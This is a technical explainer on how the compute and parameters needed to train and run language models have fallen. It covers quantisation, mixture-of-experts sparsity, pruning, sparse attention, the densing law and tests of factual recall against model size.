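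Not every serving method is safe to use in training. Gholipour and colleagues warn that the generating software and the training software can assign different probabilities to the same token, even with identical weights, because they differ in precision or programming. The weight updates depend on those probabilities, so a quantised generator can distort the training. Speculative decoding keeps the large model's probabilities and should help most towards the end of a step, when only a few long attempts remain and the batch is small. It's hard to tell how much these methods have saved in practice, because the increase in speed and the change in how much the model learned from each attempt were both reported for only 12 of the 80 methods that Gholipour and colleagues compared.

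### The ceiling on serving gains

Quantisation, like utilisation, has a limit, because a weight can't take less than one bit. Byrnes therefore argues that this kind of engineering can't sustain an exponential trend. By Erdil's figures, serving Llama 3 70B with 16-bit weights cost 70 cents per million tokens, compared with about 8 cents at an H100's full 16-bit speed and about 4 cents at its full 8-bit speed. Methods that leave the model and the chip unchanged could therefore cut the cost at most about 18-fold in this example, which a threefold yearly fall would reach in less than three years. Storing the weights in 4 bits already provides a threefold share of that reduction.

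Quantised weights, large batches and speculative decoding all reduce the time chips spend waiting for memory, so a provider that already uses one gains less from adding the others. Multiplying the speed-ups from separate papers would therefore overstate their combined effect.

The limit applies to one model on one chip. Compressing keys and values changes the model so that it needs less memory for long texts, and nobody has established how much such changes could save.

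The gains from this engineering so far are disputed. Byrnes first estimated them at up to 20-fold. A critic replied that utilisation in large training runs had varied by less than a factor of two over six years. Byrnes later kept the 20-fold figure for comparisons with a hasty first implementation, but suggested about threefold once engineers have made the easy improvements.

The two sides mostly measure different things. Better software can make a large difference to speed on fixed hardware. But chips get faster and clusters get bigger each year, and engineers have to keep improving the software just to hold utilisation steady, so an outsider would see faster hardware and no progress in software. The critic's figures also cover only training. The choice of baseline matters much more in serving, because decoding for one user takes about 0.3 per cent of an H100's arithmetic capacity. Even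 a 20-fold gain over a service that doesn't batch is modest for short texts.

### Counting new chips twice

The saving from low precision depends on hardware as well as methods. An H100 performs 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, but 8-bit formats don't speed up arithmetic on most chips from before 2020. So it is unclear whether to attribute the saving to the chip or the algorithm.

Suppose a provider replaces a chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second with one that rents for the same price and performs 1,500 trillion at 16 bits or 6,000 trillion at 4 bits. If the provider also switches to 4-bit arithmetic, and arithmetic speed is the bottleneck, the cost per token falls sixfold. An analyst could credit the chip with a 1.5-fold gain and quantisation with a fourfold gain, or credit the chip with the whole sixfold gain. But multiplying the sixfold gain in the chip's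 advertised speed by a fourfold gain from a paper on quantisation would give 24-fold, which counts the move to 4 bits twice.

Gundlach and colleagues' threefold yearly rate, inferred from prices, has a version of this problem because they subtracted a general trend in hardware value. If that trend measures speed at a fixed precision, their algorithmic rate still includes savings from new low-precision formats. If it measures speed in each chip's fastest format, the subtraction removes those savings, including the part that took years of quantisation research.

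The three- to fourfold fall they estimate from mid-2025 prices alone is less affected by this difficulty, because providers could use the same quantisation methods for old and new models. Most of that fall probably came from the models themselves, although providers may have put less effort into serving the old ones efficiently.

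## Sparsity: using only part of a model for each token

Designing a model to use only some of its weights on each token reduces the number of operations it performs per token, which quantisation and batching leave unchanged. The usual design is the mixture of experts, which also reduces the compute needed to train a model.

### How a mixture of experts works

Each layer of a transformer has two main parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately and holds most of the weights. A mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router that picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek (2024) describes the steps in its V3 model:

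1. The token arrives as a list of numbers, u. The router compares u with a learned list for each expert and gives each expert a score between 0 and 1.
2. The router selects the experts with the highest scores.
3. Only those experts process u, along with one shared expert that processes every token.
4. The layer adds the experts' outputs to u, after weighting each selected expert by its score.

In symbols, with s for an expert's score:

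output = u + shared expert(u) + Σ (s ÷ sum of selected scores) × expert(u)

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and the router selects the two with the highest scores. The model runs only those two. The first gets a weight of 0.8 ÷ 1.4, or 0.57, and the second gets 0.43.

Without correction, a router tends to send too many tokens to a few experts. The others then learn little, and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers used to add a penalty for imbalance to the training loss, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gives each expert a bias, which the router adds to the expert's score when choosing which experts to use. Each training step is followed by a small adjustment that lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises the bias of underused ones. If the second expert in the example had a bias of −0.15, its adjusted score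 would be 0.45 and the third expert would replace it. The bias affects only the selection, so the router still weights the experts' outputs by their original scores.

### Total and active parameters

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. The rest are in experts that the token doesn't use, according to the layer-by-layer count in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025). A typical layer has 257 experts with 44 million parameters each, or 11.3 billion altogether. Each token uses nine of them, the shared expert and eight that the router selects, which together have about 0.4 billion parameters.

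DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rules for training and running compute still apply, with active parameters in place of N. The table compares V3 with two dense models trained on the same amount of text.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Dense, 37 billion | Dense, 671 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Running compute per token | 74 billion FLOP | 74 billion FLOP | 1,342 billion FLOP |
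| Memory for weights at 16 bits | 1,342 GB | 74 GB | 1,342 GB |

A fair measure of the gain from sparsity compares V3 with a dense model of equal quality. V3 takes an eighteenth of the compute of a dense model with the same total size, but this overstates the gain because the dense model would be better. If V3 performed as well as, say, a dense model with 111 billion parameters trained on the same text, the gain would be threefold.

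Training and running compute fall together because the router works the same way during training. The forward and backward passes both skip the experts that the router didn't select, so cutting the active parameters by a factor of k, with the same amount of text, cuts both kinds of compute by k. Under the square-root rule, running compute would fall by only √k. Quantising a finished model, by contrast, doesn't reduce the compute used to train it.

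V3's training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. Both figures exclude earlier research and test runs. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) compares this with Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B, which took 11 times as many GPU-hours (30.84 million) on more powerful H100s. Llama also has 11 times as many active parameters, which would explain the whole difference if both models trained on about the same amount of text and used their chips equally well. But V3 also trained partly in 8-bit precision and used a different form of attention, so the ratio doesn't measure the effect of sparsity alone.

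### The price in memory and communication

All the experts must be in memory, because the next token might need any of them. At 16 bits, V3 needs at least 17 H100s just to hold its weights, while a dense model that uses the same compute per token fits on one.

For a single user, the chips read only the 37 billion active parameters per token, so V3 can be fast for anyone who can pay for the memory. Batching helps less than it does in a dense model, where the chips read the weights once for the whole batch. In a mixture of experts, different users' tokens go to different experts. Each token uses 1 in 32 of the experts that the router can choose from. If the router spreads tokens evenly and at random, a batch of 32 users needs about 64 per cent of those experts, and the chips read nearly 12 times as many weights as they would for a dense model with 37 billion parameters.

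A dense model on H100s reaches full arithmetic speed at about 295 users when texts are short. V3 reads up to 18 times as many weights for the same arithmetic, so it needs about 5,350 users. At 295 users, V3 would use as much chip time as a dense model of 671 billion parameters, because reading the weights takes equally long for both.

Again assuming equal quality, V3 would use more chip time per token than a dense model of 111 billion parameters at batch sizes between about 5 and 1,800 users. Above that range it would use less, falling to a third as much when the chips run at full arithmetic speed. These figures leave out the KV cache and communication between chips, but they show why mixtures of experts suit large services better than small ones.

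Communication between chips raises the cost further. Developers usually place the experts on different chips, so in every layer with experts, each token's data has to travel to its experts and back. DeepSeek says it avoided nearly all of this delay in training by having the chips calculate while data was in transit. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) found in tests at Amazon that spreading the experts over more chips helped up to eight chips, the number in one server, and hurt beyond that.

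### How sparse a model should be

Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, trained mixtures of experts with different sizes and degrees of sparsity, S, which they define as the fraction of experts that a token does not use. They extended the usual scaling law to:

L = e + a ÷ N^α + b ÷ D^β + c ÷ (1 − S)^λ + d ÷ ((1 − S)^δ × N^γ)

Here N is the total number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants from the fit. The last term lets the effect of sparsity depend on the model's size.

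When the total number of parameters was allowed to grow, sparser models always had lower loss for the same training compute. The best models had more parameters in total but fewer active ones, so they also took less compute to run. This benefit showed no sign of fading at larger training budgets.

With the total size fixed, as it would be for a developer with limited memory, there was a best level of sparsity. That level rises with total size because a small model that is too sparse does too little computation per token, whereas more sparsity in a large model frees compute for training on more text.

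The paper contradicts itself on how the best sparsity changes as training compute grows and total model size stays fixed. It falls according to one section but rises according to the closing discussion. Sarkar and colleagues treat the fall as the paper's finding, and a fall makes more sense. A developer with more compute but no more memory can already train the model on plenty of text, so the extra compute is better used to activate more of the model for each token.

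The results above count only FLOP. Sarkar and colleagues trained about 150 mixtures of experts with up to 79 billion total parameters, and also found that the sparsest design was always best when they counted only FLOP. They then modeled how fast a real cluster could train each design, using timings from Nvidia's B200 chips. On 512 chips, the sparsest design took 1.7 times as long per FLOP as the least sparse one they compared. Dividing the network into more, smaller experts lowered the loss but made training take up to 2.7 times as long per FLOP.

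With these costs included, the best share of inactive parameters was about 92 to 96 per cent. It did not consistently rise or fall as training time varied from 10 to 40 days or cluster size from 128 to 1,024 chips. DeepSeek-V3's share of 94.5 per cent is within that range, although DeepSeek used different chips.

To check their predictions, Sarkar and colleagues trained four of the designs, with up to 250 billion total parameters. Their ranking by chip utilisation matched the predictions. For much of training, a model with 5.6 billion active parameters had the lowest loss for a given number of FLOP, but one with 8.5 billion did better for the same chip time. The two curves were close, so this is only modest support for the method. The best sparsity would also differ on other hardware, and the study covers only training, not the cost of serving users.

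### Why estimates of the gain range from twofold to sevenfold

Gundlach and colleagues credited mixtures of experts with a constant twofold gain, based on earlier studies. One found slightly less than twofold, another found much less, and a third reported more but did not compare models at equal compute. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes starts from the same twofold figure and suggests perhaps threefold for V3, after a commenter pointed out refinements that the estimate leaves out.

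*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger gain. The researchers, at the Chinese company Ant Group, trained over 300 models and measured how much compute a dense model would need to match the loss of each mixture of experts. The gain grew with both sparsity and training compute. For a design that activates 3.1 per cent of its experts, their fitted formula gives a gain of about 4.6-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and 7.2-fold at 10²² FLOP.

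They tested the prediction by training two models on the same trillion tokens: a mixture of experts with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. The dense model took seven times as much compute to train and to run. The final losses were within about 0.01 of each other, and the sparse model averaged 45.5 per cent on a broad set of tests, compared with 44.0 per cent for the dense one.

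Differences in design explain part of the gap between these estimates. Older mixtures of experts typically had fewer and larger experts than recent ones. Tian and colleagues found that making experts smaller reduced the loss up to a point, then increased it. An earlier DeepSeek model with 2.8 billion active parameters performed about as well as a dense model with 7 billion, a 2.5-fold reduction in active parameters.

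The amount of training text also affects the comparison. One influential study from 2022 trained every model on the same amount of text and concluded that the advantage of mixtures of experts disappears at large scale. Tian and colleagues argue that this left the sparse models undertrained. According to their fits, the best mixture of experts for a budget of 10²² FLOP uses 44 per cent less compute per token than the best dense model and trains on 79 per cent more text.

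The gain is smaller when measured in chip time instead of FLOP. If a sparse model took 1.7 times as long per FLOP as a dense one, a 7.2-fold saving in compute would be a 4.2-fold saving in time. This adjustment is rough because Sarkar and colleagues' figure compares sparse designs only with each other.

Equal loss doesn't guarantee equal ability either. Abnar and colleagues found that, among models with the same pretraining loss, the sparser ones did worse at reading comprehension, perhaps because they do less computation per token. In Tian and colleagues' comparison, the sparse model did better at reading comprehension but scored only 35.7 per cent on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, against 48.0 per cent for the dense model. Having a model write out intermediate steps can make up for some of these weaknesses, though the extra tokens use up part of the compute saved by sparsity.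 In Abnar and colleagues' experiments, this helped mixtures of experts more than dense models with a similar number of active parameters.

A gain of twofold to threefold therefore seems low for a large, carefully designed mixture of experts measured in FLOP, while sevenfold is probably too high for what a developer saves in practice. Estimates of yearly progress depend on whether the gain grows with scale. If it is constant, a developer gets it only once, when switching from dense models. Tian and colleagues' formula implies that if a developer kept the same design and used 4.1 times more compute each year, the advantage over dense models would grow by about 15 per cent a year, although nobody has tested this at frontier scale.

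### Mixtures of experts among the best-value models

Price data show the same pattern of benefits at larger scale. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues compared open-weight models by their error rate on GPQA Diamond and the cost of running the test. In November 2025, mixtures of experts made up much of the price-performance frontier at medium and high cost. Dense models were the best value at the lowest cost, but none had an error rate below about 40 per cent.

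This is weak evidence that sparsity caused the difference, because the mixtures of experts in the sample are often newer and so may also have better training data and more post-training. A dense model from 2025 with the same data might have done much better than the older dense models. Tian and colleagues' test is more convincing because their two models trained on the same text.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest two reasons why dense models do well among cheaper models. An expert may need a certain minimum size to be useful, so dividing a small model into experts wouldn't help. Routing, load balancing and communication also take up a larger share of the cost when usage is low.

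### Why pruning saves less

Pruning also leaves a model with fewer weights, but it removes the same weights for every token. A mixture of experts keeps all its weights and uses only some of them for each token, so a weight that is useless for one token is still available for the next. Pruning also normally starts from a trained dense model, so it requires the full training compute and usually more for retraining.

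Xu and colleagues found that pruning can also reduce quality. Removing individual weights does less damage than removing whole parts of the network, but it usually speeds the model up very little. Ordinary chips multiply large blocks of numbers at once, and multiplying by the zeros left in place of the removed weights takes as long as multiplying by any other number. To skip scattered zeros, the software has to keep track of where they are, which can take longer than the multiplications it avoids.

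The zeros can still save memory. Suppose a developer sets half the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model to zero. The software stores the other half, plus one bit per weight to mark which ones remain. At 16 bits per weight, this takes 79 gigabytes instead of 140, a saving of 44 per cent. At 4 bits, it takes 26 gigabytes instead of 35, a saving of 25 per cent, because the markers take up as much space as before. A developer who has already quantised a model therefore gains less from pruning it.

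### Sparse attention

Mixtures of experts reduce the computation a model does with its weights but not the computation for attention, which makes up most of the total in very long texts. Sparse attention reduces the latter by having each new token attend to only some of the earlier ones. The simplest version uses a fixed window, such as the last 4,000 tokens. Other versions first estimate which earlier tokens matter, then apply full attention only to those.

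If Llama 3 70B attended to only 4,000 of 128,000 earlier tokens, attention would take about 10 billion FLOP per new token instead of 335 billion, and would read 1.3 gigabytes of cache instead of 42. To choose those 4,000 tokens, though, the model has to check all 128,000 at least roughly. If that check read 5 per cent of the cache, the model would read 3.4 gigabytes in total, about 12 times less than without sparsity.

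As a rough estimate under the same assumptions, if Mistral Large 2 had 100,000 tokens of context but read only 4,000 of them for each output token, the cost of reading the cache would fall from Erdil's $6.06 per million output tokens to about 24 cents. Selecting those 4,000 would add about 30 cents.

A fixed window also saves memory, because the software can discard older keys and values, but the model then loses direct access to anything outside the window. If the model instead selects which tokens to attend to, the software has to keep the whole cache, because any part of it might be relevant to a later token. Each long conversation then runs faster, but a server can't hold more of them at once.

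Sparse attention saves much less in pretraining, where most texts are short. DeepSeek extended V3 to texts of 128,000 tokens after the main training, in a stage that took only 4 per cent of the total chip-hours, so even a large saving there would hardly have changed the total. Sparse attention would matter more for a reasoning model, which generates many long answers during reinforcement learning.

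## How many parameters a given ability needs

The number of parameters a model needs to reach a given score appears to fall about 11-fold a year on tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning, but appears to have barely fallen since 2023 on tests of obscure facts.

### The densing law

The faster rate comes from Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, who define a model's capability density as:

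density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score ÷ the model's actual parameters

A 4-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. Nobody has trained reference models of every size, so the researchers estimated the sizes in three steps:

1. They trained small models with 5 million to 828 million parameters on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter, and fitted a scaling law. It predicts the loss on the answers to test questions, including reasoning steps written by GPT-4o.
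2. Models this small mostly score no better than chance. The researchers therefore used larger, well-trained models to fit an S-shaped curve that converts loss into a test score.
3. To rate another model, they worked backwards from its score to a loss, and from the loss to the size a reference model would need if it had trained on 1 trillion tokens.

The 2024 preprint covers 29 open-weight models that had no post-training, on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Llama 1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1. By late 2024 the densest models, Google's Gemma 2 9B and the researchers' own MiniCPM-3-4B, reached about 3. A line through the highest densities doubled every 3.3 months.

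*Nature Machine Intelligence* published a longer version in November 2025. That version covers 51 models up to April 2025 and finds a doubling every 3.5 months, or 10.8-fold a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

### What inflates the rate

Overtraining raises density even if methods don't improve, because the reference model is always trained on 1 trillion tokens. By the scaling law that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, like Llama 3 8B, has the same loss as a 23-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion. Its density would be 2.9, although training it took five times as much compute as training the larger model. If it were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, as Llama 1 was, its density would be 1.2. Longer training could therefore explain a factor of about 2.4 in the more than 30-fold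 rise in density. Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise largely to more and better training text.

The formula also exaggerates differences between the best models. A reference model trained on only 1 trillion tokens can't get below a certain loss, however large it is. As another model's loss approaches that limit, its calculated density tends to infinity.

Distillation can raise density too, since the formula doesn't count the teacher's training. But when Xiao and colleagues compared several pruned or distilled models in the 2024 sample with the larger models they came from, only Gemma 2 9B was denser than its parent. They suspect that developers hadn't trained the others for long enough.

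Training text aimed at the tests is a harder problem. Xiao and colleagues left out post-trained models because post-training data may resemble the test questions, but many developers now put such data into pretraining too. The researchers acknowledge that this makes their densities inaccurate and leave the problem for later work. MiniCPM-3-4B's density of 3 is puzzling because the reference models trained on the same body of text, so better text can't explain much of it. Longer training might explain it, as might an error in extrapolating from reference models that were at most a fifth of its size.

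Finally, the trend line follows only the models that set density records, so it could rise even if average density stayed constant. If densities varied at random around a constant average, with a typical spread of a factor of two, the densest of 29 models would be about 1.8 times as dense as the densest of the first five, on average. The rate therefore describes the best small model available at each date, and a typical developer's models may have improved more slowly.

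Prices also suggest that 11-fold a year is too fast for a general rate. If the number of parameters needed for a given ability fell 11-fold each year, and nothing else changed, the cost of running a dense model with that ability would also fall about 11-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues found a slower total fall in prices, of five- to tenfold a year.

### How many facts fit in a parameter

A model that has learned how to add can work out sums it has never seen, so one procedure replaces an endless list of answers. Facts such as the year a museum opened don't follow from anything else, so the model has to store each one. Storing a year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits.

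Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many such bits a model can hold. They trained models on biographies of invented people, with attributes chosen at random, so they knew exactly how much information the text contained. A birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities, which takes 16 bits. The birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer together took about 47 bits per person, not counting the name.

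Models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter, so storing the facts about each person took 23 or 24 parameters. Reaching 2 bits required about 1,000 exposures to each fact during training. With 100 exposures, the models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

Quantising the weights to 8 bits didn't reduce this capacity, but quantising them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. A model filled to capacity would therefore lose about two thirds of its facts going from 8 bits to 4, and save only half the memory. Ordinary models probably aren't this full, which may be why they lose less at 4 bits.

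A mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts used 8.8 per cent of its parameters for each token, but a dense model of the same total size stored only 1.3 times as many facts. The mixture of experts therefore stored nearly nine times as many facts as a dense model using the same compute per token.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated a higher limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random strings and measured how far each model could compress them. Doubling the weight precision from 16 to 32 bits raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

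Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, looked for the smallest model that could memorise a given set of random facts. Counting all parameters, the larger models stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure. The number of facts grew exponentially with the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token. But the table of token representations grew along with the facts, because every person or place in the data had its own token. For the largest set, 49,920 facts, this table held 99 per cent of the parameters.

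### Testing models on obscure facts

If each fact takes up a roughly fixed amount of space in a model, the model's knowledge of obscure facts should indicate its size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested this with 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty. An easy question asks for the capital of Portugal, and a harder one asks when National Pingtung University of Education was founded. Many of the hardest ask for a little-known computer scientist's research field, plus a paper, colleague or institution connected with them.

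Li set the levels with six models of increasing ability. A question belongs to the third level, for instance, if the third model answers it correctly and the second doesn't. The seventh level contains the questions none of the six could answer.

Li first published the work in April 2026 and later revised the scoring and removed 89 questions. In the revised version, the score is the average share of correct answers across the seven levels. Among 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the score rose by 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. Size explained 91 per cent of the variation in scores. The fitted line gives a score of about 38 per cent for a model with 7 billion parameters and 72 per cent for one with 1 trillion.

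To look for progress over time, Li fitted the scores of 100 models to both size and release date:

score = a + b × log₁₀(parameters) + c × months

If density for facts doubled every 3.5 months, halving the parameters needed for a given score, models of a fixed size should gain about 15 points a year. The measured gain was 1.6 points a year, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.5 to 4.0. Even at the top of that interval, the parameters needed for a given score would have fallen only about 1.8-fold a year.

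Li also collected developers' published scores on better-known tests, including SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with more reasoning. Li then estimated how fast scores on each test rose at a fixed model size.

| Test | Models | Variation explained by size alone | Yearly gain at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 52% | 24 points |
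| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 69% | 10 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 71% | 7 points |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 90% | 0.4 points |
| Li's questions | 93 | 91% | 1 point |

Models quickly got better at reasoning tests without getting larger, but their scores on recall tests hardly changed. The SimpleQA result is based on only ten models, but Li didn't write the questions.

For mixtures of experts, total parameters explained 67 per cent of the variation in Li's scores, and active parameters only 41 per cent. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that facts can be stored in experts that most tokens don't use. But the gap is partly due to the sample. Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan (2026), who replicated the first version of the study, point out that most of the models had between 10 billion and 40 billion active parameters, too little variation to explain much of the difference in scores. When they compared prediction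 errors instead, predictions from active parameters were only about 13 per cent worse.

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real, accurate and relevant. Quality rose with the logarithm of model size. Mixture-of-experts models followed the trend when plotted by total parameters, but they did worse than dense models of the same total size. Llama models did better than their size predicted, and Gemma and Qwen models did worse, so training also matters.

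Scores also varied widely by topic. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on school dropout in rural areas. Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 on the second topic through size alone would take about 50 trillion parameters. Larger models also don't always decline to answer when they lack the knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) found that factual accuracy rose with size among open-weight models, but larger ones did not consistently give fewer false answers.

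### The trend survived replication but the size estimates did not

Li also used the fitted line in reverse to estimate the undisclosed sizes of other models. The first version put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, a figure that spread widely online.

Sturgeon and Chan traced much of that figure to an undocumented scoring rule. The first version subtracted a point for each wrong answer, so a model that guessed badly could score below zero on a level. A model with 10 right answers and 150 wrong ones out of 200 questions would score −0.70. According to the paper, negative scores were kept, but the code replaced them with zero. This raised the average for models with under a billion parameters from about −0.39 to 0.05, but for models above 500 billion only from 0.51 to 0.57.

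Raising the small models' scores flattened the line, so each extra point corresponded to a larger increase in size. Ten more points corresponded to 4.8 times as many parameters with the rule and 2.3 times as many without it. This difference compounds as scores rise, so it is large for a model that scores well above most of the sample.

Sturgeon and Chan also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of the questions about researchers, whose names often belonged to several people. One question asked which country Cape Simpson is in, and the only accepted answer was Greenland, but there are also Cape Simpsons in Alaska and Antarctica.

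After they removed the scoring rule and the faulty questions, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90 per cent interval of 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. They don't consider that figure reliable either. Li's revised version, which doesn't penalise wrong answers, gives 4.7 trillion, with an interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

Refusals distort the estimates further, because a model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that lacks the knowledge. Li's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus falls from 892 billion parameters for version 4.5 to 236 billion for version 4.8. Li attributes the fall to more frequent refusals, not to smaller models.

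The finding of no improvement over time held up much better. Sturgeon and Chan repeated the test with adjustments for each developer and each model family, without reasoning modes, without the models that had set the difficulty levels, and with both scoring rules. In every case, the yearly change at fixed size was less than 5 points in either direction, far from what the densing law predicts.

### A limit on the densing law, not a refutation

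Li calls this result a falsification of the densing law. Sturgeon and Chan have their own doubts about the law, but they disagree with Li because the law was never meant to cover the recall of rare facts. Xiao and colleagues measured density mainly on reasoning, mathematics and programming, and Li's own comparison shows fast gains on such tests. The two results are compatible if developers have learned to fit more skill, but not more facts, into each parameter.

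*Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) supports this distinction with controlled training runs, which compared models of different sizes trained with the same compute budgets. For a given budget, the best model for knowledge questions was larger, and trained on less text, than the best model for programming. The difference remained after accounting for how much of the training text was relevant to each skill. Overtraining a small model therefore suits programming better than recall, which may help explain why density rose so fast on the tests that Xiao and colleagues chose.

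The storage limit alone doesn't explain why recall has stayed flat. Li's questions contain only some 13,000 bits of information at 9 bits each, which a network with several thousand parameters could hold. Scores on them indicate a model's size only if the questions are a representative sample of everything it has learned, which they wouldn't be if a developer deliberately trained on them.

Existing models are also well below the limit. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters could hold all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks, yet a model that size answers only about 38 per cent of Li's questions. Most obscure facts appear too rarely in training, and useless text further reduces how many facts a model stores. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored one twentieth as many useful facts as they did without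 junk, after seeing each fact 100 times. When a special token marked the useful passages, much as a web address might, the models stored half as many as they did without junk.

Better training could therefore put more facts into a model of fixed size, at least for a while. The flat trend shows that developers of open-weight models didn't achieve this between 2023 and mid-2026, but they may have cared more about other abilities, so the trend doesn't prove it was impossible.

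### Frontier models have shrunk and grown again

OpenAI has never confirmed the size of GPT-4, but leaks in 2023 put it at about 1.8 trillion parameters. In December 2024, Erdil argued for Epoch AI that leading models had since become several times smaller than GPT-4. He estimated from their prices and speeds that GPT-4o had roughly 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet roughly 400 billion. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, as OpenAI put more effort into post-training.

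Li's scores weakly support the idea that models shrank. GPT-4o answered 65.4 per cent of the questions and GPT-4 answered 68.6 per cent, which corresponds to GPT-4o having 1.6 times fewer parameters. That is much less than the ninefold reduction Erdil estimated, but both reductions are within Li's margin of error. Scores later rose from 75.8 per cent for GPT-5 to 82.6 per cent for GPT-5.5. If training and refusals were the same for both models, GPT-5.5 would have 2.7 times as many parameters as GPT-5.

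The sizes of open-weight models are public, and the largest have kept growing. Meta's Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters in mid-2024, and DeepSeek-V3 had 671 billion at the end of that year. In 2026, Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 had about 1 trillion, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 1.6 trillion. The newer models are mixtures of experts, so their developers could add capacity to store facts without adding much computation per token.

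### Why parameter count is a poor measure of progress

A small model can search for facts it lacks, but processing the results takes computation. An 8-billion-parameter model that processes 5,000 tokens of search results performs about 80 trillion operations. A mixture of experts with 32 billion active parameters that has the answer stored in its parameters and generates 100 tokens performs about 6 trillion. The small model needs far less memory but does over 12 times as much arithmetic on this question. For a mathematics problem that requires no search, it could need less of both.

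The number of parameters an ability needs therefore depends heavily on how much of it is recall rather than skill. At the densing law's rate, the abilities of a 1-trillion-parameter model would fit into about 9 billion parameters after two years. That may be roughly right for some kinds of mathematics and programming. But if recall at a fixed size does not improve, the smaller model would answer only about 39 per cent of Li's questions, against 72 per cent for the larger one.

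## Using one rate of progress in place of the other in forecasts

Forecasters often want to know how fast the compute required to run a model has fallen, but have an estimate only for the compute required to train one. They usually assume that both fall at about the same rate. An early source for that assumption is *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured progress in image recognition.

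### Training and running gains in image recognition

Hernandez and Brown trained later image classifiers until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, and counted the operations this took. Their copy of AlexNet had the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1 per cent of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less training compute than AlexNet to reach that accuracy, so training efficiency had doubled every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year.

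Hernandez and Brown had only two comparisons for inference compute. In 2017, ShuffleNet matched AlexNet with 18 times fewer operations per image, a doubling of efficiency every 15 months. EfficientNet-b0 matched ResNet-50, a stronger classifier than AlexNet, with 10 times fewer operations after three and a half years, a doubling every 13 months. Hernandez and Brown concluded that training and inference efficiency might improve at somewhat similar rates, but warned that they had far fewer data points for inference than for training.

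Under the square-root rule, running compute falls only by the square root of the fall in training compute. A doubling of training efficiency every 16 months cuts training compute about 13-fold in five years, so running compute should have fallen 3.7-fold, not 18-fold. The rule could still hold for language models, because it assumes that developers scale the amount of training text along with the model. The image classifiers all learned from the same photographs, and developers could only choose how many times to go through them.

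Hernandez and Brown also split each training gain into fewer passes through the photographs and fewer operations per pass. Every pass covers the same number of photographs, so the second factor also shows how much less compute the classifier takes to run.

| Classifier | Saving from fewer passes | Saving per pass | Total training saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 11-fold | 0.38-fold | 4.3-fold |
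| MobileNet | 8.2-fold | 1.35-fold | 11-fold |
| ShuffleNet | 3.8-fold | 5.5-fold | 21-fold |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5-fold | 5.5-fold | 25-fold |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22-fold | 2.0-fold | 44-fold |

GoogLeNet took less than a quarter of AlexNet's compute to train but 2.6 times as much to run. EfficientNet-b0 reduced training compute 44-fold compared with AlexNet, but reduced the compute needed to run it only twofold. The two ShuffleNets came close to the square-root rule, under which they would need 4.6 and 5 times less compute to run than AlexNet.

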